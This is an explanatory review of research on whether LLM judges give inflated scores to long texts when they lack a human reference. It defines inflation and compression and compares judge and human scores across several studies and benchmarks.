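# Why LLM judges may give inflated scores to long text when they have no human reference

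## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean for its scores to be inflated?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare texts, usually ones written by another model. Developers use judges to check whether a new version of a chatbot answers better than the old one, researchers use them to rank systems on benchmarks, and some training methods use their scores as rewards. The practice spread in 2023 and now extends to documents of many thousands of words. Judges' scores are cheap and fast to produce, but a recurring complaint is that they tend to be too high, particularly when the judge has only a rubric and no human-written example.

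### From prompt to score

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as an impartial judge and consider the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail of a chatbot's answer. They gave it the user's question and the answer, then asked for a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so that a program could extract the number.

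Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, added some machinery. Their prompt describes the task (rate a summary of a news article) and one criterion with its scale, such as coherence from 1 to 5. From this the model first writes its own list of evaluation steps. The researchers then append the article and the summary, and the model fills in a form with a digit. Raw digits turned out to be a poor measure, because models mostly output whole numbers and often settle on the same one. So Liu and colleagues weighted each possible score *s* by the probability *p(s)* that the model assigns to it:

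score = sum of *p(s)* × *s*

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 3 and 0.4 to a score of 4, the summary gets 3.4. GPT-4 did not expose those probabilities at the time, so the researchers sampled twenty answers and estimated the probabilities from how often each score appeared.

Both set-ups are examples of pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores one text without seeing a competing text. In comparative judging, the judge sees two or more texts and says which is better. Comparing every pair takes many judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts (100 reports make 4,950 pairs). Comparison also gives no absolute score, so one of two bad reports still wins. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) identifies rubric-based grading, educational feedback and reward modelling as uses that need an absolute score. The two methods can also give conflicting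 results. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), notes that a judge may score one text 5 and another 4, then fail to prefer the higher-scoring one when it sees them side by side. Inflation applies only to pointwise scores, because a verdict of "A is better" has no level that could be too high.

People use LLM judges to grade reports, essays, stories and literature surveys mainly because human grading is expensive. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which tests judges on texts that average about 9,250 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most earlier tests used texts of a few hundred tokens. Human marks for 640 of the benchmark's research reports cost about $2,260, even though the annotators scored only organisation, presentation and bias and did not check every fact. Eight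 graduate students worked on a set of medical reviews in the same benchmark for about 100 renminbi an hour, which came to some 58,000 renminbi, or roughly 580 hours of work. Crowd workers cost less, but *STORIUM* (2020), which describes a platform for writing stories with a machine's help, reports that whole stories were too long to show them, and that the time they spent suggested most had not read even the context they were given.

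Besides the text it grades, a judge may have a rubric, source material, a reference, or any combination of these, and the literature tends not to distinguish them clearly. A rubric states the criteria, such as the requirement that a news summary's sentences build on one another. Source material is whatever the text is supposed to be faithful to, such as the article being summarized. A reference is an example of a finished answer, ideally by a human expert, and for a news summary it could be a journalist's own summary of the same article. The G-Eval judge has the article and the criteria but no journalist's summary, so its grading is reference-free.

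Papers differ in what they count as a reference. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, distinguish references from source material, which they call "context". The "reference" condition of Chen and colleagues includes reference answers, expert-written reports and task-specific evidence. For mathematics problems, Zheng and colleagues had the judge model write the reference answer itself. A claim that references help or don't help is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the judge saw. When the judge sees none, it bases its rating on the prompt and on what *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) calls the judge's "internal model of what a quality output is".

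### From overlap metrics to judges

Automatic scoring long depended on human references. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) offered a quick substitute for human evaluation of machine translation, which could take weeks or months while developers changed their systems daily. It measures how close a translation is to professional human translations by counting the words and short phrases (up to four words) they share, and it lowers the score of translations that are too short. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) applied the same idea to summaries.

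A BLEU score depends on the number of reference texts, so it can't be read as a grade. The same human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. The scores were useful for ranking systems under identical conditions, but even then they penalized good text that was worded differently from the references, which is a serious defect when a task has many good answers. Later metrics compared meanings through embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, but they still compared the text with a reference, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*.

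Liu and colleagues posted G-Eval in March 2023, and Zheng and colleagues followed with MT-Bench in June. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, GPT-4 under the G-Eval prompt reached an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human scores, compared with 0.192 for ROUGE-1, which counts single words. GPT-4 did this without a human-written reference, so the method could also be used on tasks that had none. But this also meant that the judge had no human-written example of a good answer.

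Researchers validated LLM judges much as they had validated earlier metrics, by checking whether the scores correlated with human ratings. Unlike the scores of earlier metrics, a judge's scores look like grades.

### Inflation and its neighbours

Let *J* be the judge's score for a text and *H* the human score for the same text on the same scale. Score inflation is the average of the difference over a set of texts:

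inflation = mean of (*J* − *H*)

Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the model Qwen3-Max gave 9.26 to a report with a human score of 5.87, a difference of 3.39. A single case could be an accident, so the definition uses the average difference. That average can also be negative. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work in which LLM essay graders scored below humans.

A judge can be inaccurate without inflating its scores, so it matters whether its errors are above or below the human scores. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five judges with human experts on 302 answers and reports both absolute and signed differences. GPT-5.4's scores differed from the human scores by 10.2 percentage points on average, but its average signed difference was only −1.1 because its overestimates and underestimates nearly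 cancelled. The other four judges scored higher than the experts overall.

Suppose that people have graded six reports on a scale from 1 to 5, and that three judges grade the same reports.

| Report | Human | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Mean** | **3.0** | **4.0** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

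All three judges have an inflation of exactly 1.0, but their faults differ. Subtracting one point from each of judge A's scores gives the human scores. Judge B has score compression, which means its scores fall in such a narrow band that texts of different quality receive the same mark. Subtracting a point corrects B's average, but the scores remain useless for telling a poor report from a decent one. Judge C spreads its scores as widely as the human raters do but ranks the reports in reverse order.

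Correlation reveals the problems with judges B and C but not with judge A. The usual (Pearson) correlation compares how far the judge's scores and the human scores are from their own averages. Judge A adds one point to every human score, which also raises its average by one point, so the distances don't change and the correlation is a perfect 1, the same as if it had copied the human scores exactly. Judge C's correlation is −1, and judge B's is undefined because its scores are all the same. Rank correlation doesn't reveal the problem with A either, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the scores.

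The same limitation affects one of the best-known results in favour of judges. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. To compute this for pointwise scores, they converted the scores into pairwise verdicts and left out the ties. Judge A would reach 100% on that measure, and Judge B would not be counted at all because it produces only ties. With ties included, GPT-4's pointwise scores agreed with the humans 60% of the time on the first question of each conversation, and the humans agreed with one another 63% of the time. Those figures are respectable for ranking, but they don't show whether GPT-4's scores were too high. Neither does the main accuracy measure of LongJudgeBench, which also converts pointwise report scores into pairs.

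The remedy is to report the average gap between judge and human scores as well. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports both measures. The judge's correlation with human raters averaged 0.30 over three tasks, and the gap in mean scores was +0.33 for texts that people had produced with GPT models and +0.15 for texts produced with Claude models.

Compression can occur without inflation. A judge that gave all six reports a 3 would have an inflation of zero but could not tell any of them apart. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM evaluators compressed their scores towards the middle of the scale. Near the top of the scale, inflation can also cause compression. If a seventh report had earned a 5 from the human raters, judge A could not have given it a 6. It would have given a 5, the same score it gave reports 4 and 6, and so would have lost some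 of its ability to rank the reports.

Authorship bias is how much more a judge inflates scores for machine-written text than for human-written text of the same human-rated quality. Suppose people wrote reports 1, 2 and 4 and a model wrote 3, 5 and 6, so each group has human scores of 2, 3 and 4. Judge A adds one point to everything, so its authorship bias is zero. Another judge might score the human-written reports exactly as people did and give every machine-written one a 5. Its overall inflation is also 1.0, but its authorship bias is 2.0. Most evaluations of models use only machine-written text, so they would show this judge's inflation as 2.0 but not that it is zero for human-written text. This concern dates back to G-Eval, whose GPT-4 judge scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones even where people preferred the human-written ones.

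### Whose scores count as the human scores

All these definitions depend on *H*, which is usually an average over people who disagree. Papineni and colleagues noted in 2002 that some of their raters were "more liberal than others". To correct for this, they compared each rater's marks across systems, which cancels out the rater's generosity. That works for ranking systems, but inflation concerns the level of the scores, and this method doesn't establish which rater's level is right.

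Human raters disagree moderately about long reports. Chen and colleagues report 68% agreement between expert raters on one of their two sets of research reports. For the other set, they report an intraclass correlation of 0.76 (a measure of consistency between raters, with a maximum of 1), calculated after a third annotator had settled the large disagreements.

The choice of panel can matter much more than that. SummEval includes separate ratings by three experts and five crowd workers for the same 1,600 summaries. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored all the summaries with one judge and found an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the crowd's result, because the workers agreed with one another quite well (a single worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the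 other four). The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The panels differed in procedure as well as skill, since only the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores.

Narayanan's result concerns ranking, but panels also differ in how they use the scale. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that, on the SummEval summaries, crowd workers spread their ratings for consistency and fluency more evenly than experts did. The two LLM judges in that study gave high marks for consistency, as the experts did, but much lower marks than the experts for fluency, so whether a judge scores above or below a panel can depend on the criterion. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average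 ratings than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy, which counts as inflation by the definition above.

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) cite an earlier finding that English teachers clearly preferred human-written stories to machine-written ones, while crowd workers who rated the two kinds separately showed no such preference. Expert ratings seem to be a better standard than crowd ratings for long, demanding text, but few people can afford to collect many of them.

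Inflation therefore depends on which humans the judge is compared with. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that a gap between judge and humans may come from a bias in the judge, a bias in the humans, or a harmless difference in how they use the scale. If a crowd panel had rated the six reports one point higher than the experts did, the same scores from Judge A would be inflated by 1.0 relative to the experts and by zero relative to the crowd.

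## How much higher than human scores are judges' scores?

Few studies report a judge's average and a human average for the same texts on the same scale. In five that do, the judge's average ranges from about a tenth of the scale above the human average to about a tenth below it. Judges score higher than people more often than lower, but in two of the five studies the judge was stricter, and most of the samples are small.

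### Research reports

An LLM judge clearly inflated its scores for reports by deep research agents, which are programs that plan web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety system for such agents and describes how an LLM judge scored the finished reports from 1 to 5 on coherence, credibility, safety, depth and breadth. A sample log lists o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, as the judge. To check the judge, 11 doctoral students in computer science rated 30 randomly chosen reports on the same scale. The students' average was 4.04 and the judge's was 4.48. The paper gives the gap as 0.43, which is about 11% of the scale's four-point range and almost as large as the standard deviation of the human scores.

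The grading appears to have been reference-free, since the paper argues that open-ended research rarely has a single correct answer. The judge scored higher than the students on every criterion, with the smallest gap for coherence (+0.25) and the largest for depth (+0.56) and breadth (+0.55). A rater can judge coherence from the text alone, but judging depth and breadth requires knowing what a good report on the subject would have contained. The lack of a reference might therefore matter more for those two criteria, although differences of this size across 30 reports are weak evidence. The gap for safety was 0.41, and it could hardly have been larger because the judge's average of 4.97 was so close to the maximum.

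The students and the judge also rated 30 of the web sources the agents had found. The gap was wider here, with 4.02 from the judge and 3.38 from the students. It was widest for timeliness, where the judge scored the sources 0.75 higher. Huang and colleagues explain that many pages showed no clear publication date, so people struggled to tell how old they were, while the model could guess from the content. That may explain the gap in timeliness, but not why the judge also scored the sources 0.61 higher on authority and 0.58 higher on helpfulness.

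Huang and colleagues call the judge "reasonably aligned with human evaluation", though slightly more positive. That description is fair for comparing versions of a system, provided the gap between the judge's scores and the students' is steady. But the two averages don't show whether the gap is steady, and anyone who reads 4.48 as a grade will think better of the reports than the students did.

Scores for single reports can be much further off. In the Qwen3-Max case mentioned earlier, where the gap was 3.39, the user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Chen and colleagues describe a second report that the same judge scored at 8.85 and people scored at 5.37. It was supposed to explain a new communication method called Streamable HTTP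 but mostly described a different streaming feature. The researchers picked both cases to illustrate failures, so the typical error is probably much smaller.

### Arabic answers and a checklist of known errors

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (July 2026) gives a firmer estimate, based on 302 answers and five judges. Its questions are about Egyptian and Iraqi culture and dialect. For each question, a native-speaking expert wrote a reference answer and turned it into a list of required points. The expert then read each chatbot's answer and added a penalty for every error. The score is the points earned minus the penalties, as a percentage of the maximum, so it can be negative. One answer about the colloquial names of Iraqi banknotes scored −26 out of 37, or −70%.

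The judges saw the criteria and their weights but not the experts' verdicts. The experts' average score was 36.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 6.1 percentage points higher and Qwen Plus 6.6 points higher, while GPT-5.4 was the only judge to average below the experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro (3.3 points higher) and Grok 4.3 (2.0 points higher) graded only about 200 answers each, because the study didn't let a judge grade a model from its own company. Grok's average gap was small partly because its large errors in both directions offset each other. Its scores were off by 13 points on average, the most of any judge.

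The rubric's design may explain some of this leniency. The penalties cover only errors that the expert had found, so a judge can disagree about a penalty only by failing to confirm the error, which raises the score. Disagreements about the required points can raise or lower the score. GPT-5.4's scores were slightly lower than the experts' because it sometimes withheld credit that they gave. But the rubric also listed the exact errors to look for, which should have made them easier to catch than in ordinary grading.

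Only one human expert graded each answer, and the Egyptian experts graded more leniently than the Iraqi ones. The same judge's scores could therefore look more or less inflated depending on the dialect.

### Judges that are stricter than people

Like the essay graders mentioned earlier, the LLM judge in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) scored below humans. Komarla tested a tool for lawyers who bring claims under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets defendants challenge convictions and sentences with statistical evidence of racial disparity. Ordinary software computes the statistics, and GPT-5-mini turns them into a written report. GPT-5-mini also scored 30 of these reports, as did human raters with at least advanced undergraduate training in statistics. The model and the raters both saw the report, the raw statistics and the rubric, and scored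 each criterion from 0 to 1.

The judge's average score was 0.71, lower than the human average of 0.76. They differed most on whether a report explained the limitations of the data (for instance, that the prison records leave out people who were never convicted), where the judge gave 0.75 and people gave 0.94. The judge was also stricter about sample size, giving 0.49 where people gave 0.61 for two of the three statistical methods. It was more generous only about the treatment of p-values, where it gave 0.89 and people gave 0.84.

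Chance variation in the judge's scores can't explain the gap on data limitations. Komarla had GPT-5-mini score every criterion 15 times per report, and the repeated scores for data limitations had an average standard deviation of only 0.01. We can't tell from the scores whether the judge was too strict or the people too generous, and Komarla allows for both.

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *Beyond Case Law*, a study that covers Korean fire-safety law. They collected questions that members of the public had sent to a government petition portal, and the National Fire Agency's official answers. GPT-4o, as the judge, saw the question, the official answer and a model's answer. It was told to return 1 if the model's answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and 0 otherwise. To check the judge, two of the researchers independently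 graded answers that GPT-4o had written.

The judge passed 62.1% of the answers, while the people passed 72.0%. The judge and the people agreed in 88.3% of cases. The judge rejected an answer that the people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9%.

Chae and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's strictness to the official answers, which were often brief. GPT-4o tended to mark down answers that contained more specific detail than the official ones. It also rejected some correct answers for not being specific enough. The human raters could consult the relevant legal texts as well as the official answer. The judge's prompt didn't include those texts, so GPT-4o had less information to judge answers that went beyond the official wording.

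These are short answers marked pass or fail, so they are weak evidence of how a judge would score a long report. But in both the Korean and the Californian study, the judge graded text from the same model it ran on and was still stricter than the people. If the judges had any preference for their own writing, it wasn't strong enough to inflate the average.

### Three examiners and 26 judges

How much higher LLM judges score Thai bar-exam essays than humans do depends on which examiners one trusts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 42 law students and practitioners and eight language models answer the same three questions. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked the essays out of 10 without knowing that some came from machines. All three examiners and 26 LLM judges marked the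 same 15 answers. The examiners and judges all used the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer written by the examiners, and the candidate's answer.

The examiners' average scores were 4.67, 6.33 and 6.30. The three judges that the researchers studied most closely averaged 5.93 (Claude 4.6 Opus), 6.13 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 6.20 (GPT-5.4 Pro). On average, these judges scored 0.32 points above all three examiners but 0.23 points below the two examiners who agreed with each other.

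More than half of that 0.32-point gap comes from three answers. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive section of the law. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8 and the three judges gave them between 5.5 and 7. The regulation doesn't specify how to mark such an omission, so calling the judges' scores inflated here means siding with the strict examiner. On the other 12 answers, the judges scored only about 0.2 points above the examiners.

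The full panel of 26 judges shows a similar pattern. By the study's published averages, at least 18 scored above the mean of all three examiners, but only about ten scored above the mean of the two examiners who agreed. None consistently marked the disputed answers as low as the strict examiner did.

Signs of inflation are clearer across all 150 answers. Each question had one examiner, who marked all 50 candidates' answers, and the human marks average about 4.1. Most judges averaged between 4.6 and 5.1 on the same answers, roughly half a point to a full point higher. This sample is ten times as large, but each answer had only one human mark, so one harsh or generous examiner could shift the result for a whole question.

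### What separates lenient from strict judges

The table shows the judges that graded the full set of texts in each comparison. For the Arabic answers, each judge's mean is the experts' mean plus the reported gap. The Thai rows show averages across the three closely studied judges.

| Study | Texts | Judge | Human raters | Human mean | Judge mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, October 2025 | 30 research reports | Probably o4-mini | 11 doctoral students | 4.04 of 5 | 4.48 | +0.43 |
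| *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, July 2026 | 302 Arabic answers | Claude Opus 4.7 | One expert per answer | 36.2% | 42.3% | +6.1 points |
| Same study | Same answers | GPT-5.4 | Same experts | 36.2% | 35.1% | −1.1 points |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues, June 2026 | 15 Thai bar-exam answers | Three models | All three examiners | 5.77 of 10 | 6.09 | +0.32 |
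| Same study | Same answers | Same models | The two who agreed | 6.32 of 10 | 6.09 | −0.23 |
| Komarla, April 2026 | 30 sentencing-evidence reports | GPT-5-mini | People trained in statistics | 0.76 of 1 | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| Chae and colleagues, 2026 | Answers on fire-safety law | GPT-4o | Two of the researchers | 72.0% passed | 62.1% passed | −9.9 points |

In these cases, having a reference doesn't determine whether a judge is lenient or strict. The judge of the Korean answers had one and was strict. The Thai judges had one and were slightly lenient or slightly strict, depending on the examiners. The Arabic judges had a rubric that contained the substance of an expert's answer, and four out of five were lenient. The judge of the sentencing reports had no reference and was strict. So a missing reference can't be the only cause of inflation, though it could be one of several. To measure its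 effect, researchers have to give the same judge the same texts with and without a reference.

The type of rubric fits the pattern better. Huang and colleagues asked for ratings of broad qualities such as depth, and the judge was lenient on all of them. Both strict judges had to check for specific requirements. Under Komarla's rubric, for example, the judge checks whether a report puts its sample size in context, and a balanced analysis generally needs at least a 60–40 split between the two groups. A judge that applies such a requirement literally can easily be harsher than a person who gives credit for a reasonable attempt. But the Arabic rubric also lists specific requirements, and most judges were lenient with it, perhaps because its penalties could produce errors in only one direction.

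Judges can differ considerably in the scores they give the same texts under the same rubric. On the 15 Thai answers, GPT-5.5 Pro averaged about 7.4 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale about 4.9, while the examiners averaged 5.8. A model's maker doesn't predict whether it will be strict or lenient. GPT-5.4 was the one strict judge of the Arabic answers, but its smaller relative GPT-5.4 Mini was among the most lenient judges of the Thai ones (about 6.7 on average). GPT-5.4 Mini often wrote that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete but still gave a high mark because the final answer was correct. A correction worked out for one judge may therefore be wrong for the next version of the same model.

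A judge might also look strict because less specialised human raters overlook faults that an expert would catch. The two researchers who graded the Korean answers weren't legal specialists, and Komarla's raters needed only undergraduate statistics. The Arabic experts, who had written the questions and model answers, were stricter than four of the five judges. But the doctoral students in Huang and colleagues' study were also stricter than the judge, even though they rated reports on subjects well outside computer science. Experts don't always share a standard either. Two qualified Thai examiners' average scores for the same answers differed by 1.7 points, about five times the gap between the judges and the full panel.

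The gap may also depend on how good the texts are. The Arabic study suggests that judges give weak answers too much credit for the few surface details those answers get right, and undervalue subtle points in strong answers. If that holds generally, the same judge's scores would exceed human scores by more on poor texts than on good ones. The Thai results are consistent with this. The examiners gave the 15 shared answers 5.8 on average and the whole set about 4.1, and the judges' scores exceeded the examiners' by more on the whole set. This is only weak evidence, because the two comparisons also used the examiners differently.

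The five studies differ in task, rubric, judge and raters, so no one can tell how much each factor contributes. The evidence is strongest for the type of rubric and the choice of judge, in the judge's case because the effect appears within single studies.

### Ranking long texts and finding the bad ones

The largest body of evidence on very long texts is LongJudgeBench, which measures judges' accuracy, not how high their scores are. Chen and colleagues (June 2026) built it from two collections of research reports and one each of scientific surveys, creative writing, step-by-step reasoning and medical reviews. For the reasoning texts, the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. For everything else, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same text as the experts.

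Eight judges each chose between two texts under four combinations of prompt, rubric and reference. The average accuracy over these 32 combinations was 0.56, compared with 0.5 for random choice. Only 12 combinations exceeded 0.60, and the best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 0.67. Accuracy averaged 0.65 on an older collection of research reports, 0.50 on medical reviews, and only 0.45 on a newer collection of research reports that kept the tables, figures and layout of the original documents. Greater length made judges less accurate on three of the six collections and had no consistent effect on the others.

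A judge can have an accuracy of 0.45, worse than a coin toss, without ever preferring the worse report, because the benchmark counts a tie as an error when the experts prefer one report. A judge with compressed scores produces many such ties. The benchmark also counts an error when a judge refuses to grade a text or when the material is too long for it to read. The low figures show that these judges are unreliable for ranking long reports, but not how much of the problem is compression and how much is wrong preferences.

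Developers often need only to find the few bad outputs among many acceptable ones, not to rank them all. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, studied this task with a panel of LLM judges and crowd workers. Both had difficulty picking out poor free-form texts, though the judges did better overall. Panels of cheaper models agreed less with developers' own judgments of low quality than panels of frontier models did, although earlier work on short factual questions had found cheap panels adequate.

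This finding is also about accuracy, and it doesn't show that the judges' scores were too high on average. The average gap can also hide the problem that Li and colleagues studied. Suppose 5 out of 100 texts deserve a 1 on a five-point scale, and a judge gives each of them a 4 while scoring the other 95 exactly as people would. Its average score is only 0.15 points too high, but it has missed all five texts that the developer needed to find.

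## Do scores fall when the judge is given a reference?

Scores usually fall for exam answers and student code, where a few researchers have given the same judge the same texts with and without a reference. For long prose, researchers have instead mostly measured whether a reference helps the judge rank texts as people would.

A reference can improve a judge's ranking of texts without lowering its average score. If the judge scores the bad texts one point lower and an equal number of good texts one point higher, the ranking may improve a lot while the average stays the same.

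### Exam answers and student code

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring how a reference affects score inflation. It used programs that 570 students wrote for a computer vision exam. Two people independently graded each student's work out of 35 points, and the researchers treated the average as the correct mark. The LLM judges saw the question, the student's code, a rubric, grading guidelines, a breakdown of the marks and a reference solution.

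With all of this in the prompt, Flash-Lite, the cheapest tier of Google's Gemini models, marked 1.78 points below the human graders on average. When the researchers removed only the reference solution, it marked 3.30 points above them. This rise of about 5 points is 15% of the scale and roughly twice the average disagreement between the two human graders (2.61 points). Removing the guidelines or the breakdown of marks instead changed the judge's average error by at most 0.12 points.

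So the reference made a lenient judge slightly harsh. It made another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, less accurate. With the reference solution, Qwen marked 7.35 points below the humans, and removing the solution cut its average error by 3.12 points. Habibullah and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on the solution. On a second exam, from a machine learning course, removing the solution made almost no difference to that model.

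In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six LLM judges grade machine-written answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges saw the full rubric including the official answer, then the official answer without the detailed criteria, then neither. Removing the criteria raised scores by only 0.016 of full marks. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 0.074 of full marks and lowered the intraclass correlation between judges from 0.888 to 0.628.

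That rise may understate the effect. Three of the twelve questions were essays, for which the exam boards publish no official answer, so there was no reference to remove. The scores also started high (about 0.87 of full marks over the larger set of questions in the study), which left limited room for them to rise.

No human graded these answers, so we can't tell how much of the 0.074 is inflation and how much comes from the official answer making the judges too strict. The scores for the official answers, which Lin also had the judges grade as if a student had submitted them, suggest that the judges were less accurate without a reference. These answers earned 0.990 of full marks in the main experiment but 0.957 when the judges had no official answer to check against. Without it, the judges marked perfect answers down and other answers up, which narrowed the range of scores as well as raising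 the average.

The loss also depended on the question. With the full rubric, the judges' scores clearly separated the six sets of answers on five questions. Without the official answer, the scores separated them just as well on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves. On questions that the judges could only check against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of what it had been.

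In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges marked answers to school and textbook physics questions with an average error of roughly 4% to 12% of the marks, whether or not they had the correct solution. These models could presumably solve most of the problems unaided, so the solution gave them little new information.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, asked LLM judges to mark answers correct or incorrect in three languages. They tested how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where a reference answer appeared in the prompt. Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers, which inflates the pass rate as well as making the verdicts less accurate. Adding one flipped as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the typical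 change could be much smaller. For a subset of the answers, the changes generally agreed with human annotations, which suggests that the reference corrected the judges and didn't just make them harsher. The verdicts concern correctness, as does *No Free Labels* (2025), which compares LLM judges with human annotators, and correctness is only part of what makes a long report good.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) made small changes to a scoring prompt and counted how many scores changed. Adding a reference answer labelled as worth full marks changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the collection of answers. But replacing the digits 1 to 5 with letter grades also changed between 18% and 31% of them, so some of the changes that follow a new reference may reflect the ordinary instability of judges. The full-mark reference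 also brought the scores closer to the human ranking, which suggests that the changes weren't all noise. Li and colleagues don't give the average score before and after, though they note that one judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave the maximum to more than half of the answers when it had no reference.

Even with a reference, a judge's scores can differ a lot from a human grader's. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), 23 models answered 43 essay questions in the style of the final exam for chartered financial analysts. A certified human grader gave the answers 5.6 points more on average than an LLM judge that had the answer key. The researchers attributed the gap partly to the key, whose answers were generally shorter than the models', and partly to a prompt that told the judge to be strict. They didn't run the judge without the key, so the two effects can't be separated. Chae and colleagues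 also found their judge too strict on the Korean legal answers discussed earlier when the official answer was brief.

Human examples can even raise scores. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a bioinformatics course where LLMs graded students' assignments. A prompt with only a rubric produced strict grading, one with only examples graded by teaching assistants produced lenient grading, and one with both fell in between. A graded example isn't quite a reference, because it shows the mark a piece of work received rather than an ideal answer. The judge may learn from it how much credit people give for a partly right answer.

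### Scoring a report against another report

The best-known attempt to use references for long text is RACE, a scoring method that *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced to evaluate deep research agents. The benchmark has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. RACE uses a reference because, in preliminary experiments, judges that scored one report at a time tended to give uniformly high marks, which hid real differences in quality. The paper gives no figures for this.

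In RACE, the judge reads the task and, before seeing any report, decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times and averages the results. In one sample prompt, the task is to assess whether suburban charging stations for electric cars are a good investment, and the weights are 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15.

For each of the four qualities, the judge then writes criteria that suit the task, with weights that add up to 1. Another sample task asks how remote work affects commercial property in large American cities. One of its criteria for comprehensiveness, with a weight of 0.15, is whether the report examines differences between cities.

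Only now does the judge read the reports, after a separate step has stripped out their citations. It sees the report under evaluation (the target) and a reference report on the same task in a single prompt, along with all the criteria. For each criterion it writes a short comparison and gives both reports a score from 0 to 10. A weighted average of the criterion scores gives each report a score for each quality, and a weighted average of those gives it a total. If *T* is the target's total and *R* is the reference's, then:

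final score = *T* / (*T* + *R*)

A report as good as the reference gets 0.5, or 50 after Du and colleagues multiply the result by 100. The top systems in their first results scored 48.88 (Gemini Deep Research), 46.98 (OpenAI Deep Research) and 42.25 (Perplexity Deep Research).

Du and colleagues selected the reference reports from the AI-written output of Gemini Deep Research in April 2025. RACE therefore tests whether a good example helps a judge, but not whether an example written by a human expert would help.

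### What the ratio does to inflation

Suppose a judge that doesn't inflate scores would give the target 8 and the reference 8.5. The table shows how different kinds of inflation change the final score.

| Judge's error | Target | Reference | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.485 |
| Raises both scores by 10% | 8.8 | 9.35 | 0.485 |
| Adds 1 point to both | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.486 |
| Adds 1 point to the target only | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.514 |
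| Gives both the maximum | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.500 |

A common multiplier cancels exactly, because it appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. A common addition cancels only in part. If the judge adds *a* points to both reports, the distance of the final score from 0.5 becomes:

(*T* − *R*) / (2 × (*T* + *R* + 2*a*))

A larger *a* moves every report's score closer to 0.5. The effect is tiny when the two reports are of similar quality, as in the table, but larger for a weak report. For example, a target that deserves 4 against a reference that deserves 8 should get 0.333, but adding one point to both raises this to 0.357. So this kind of inflation still raises the scores of poor reports more than those of good ones.

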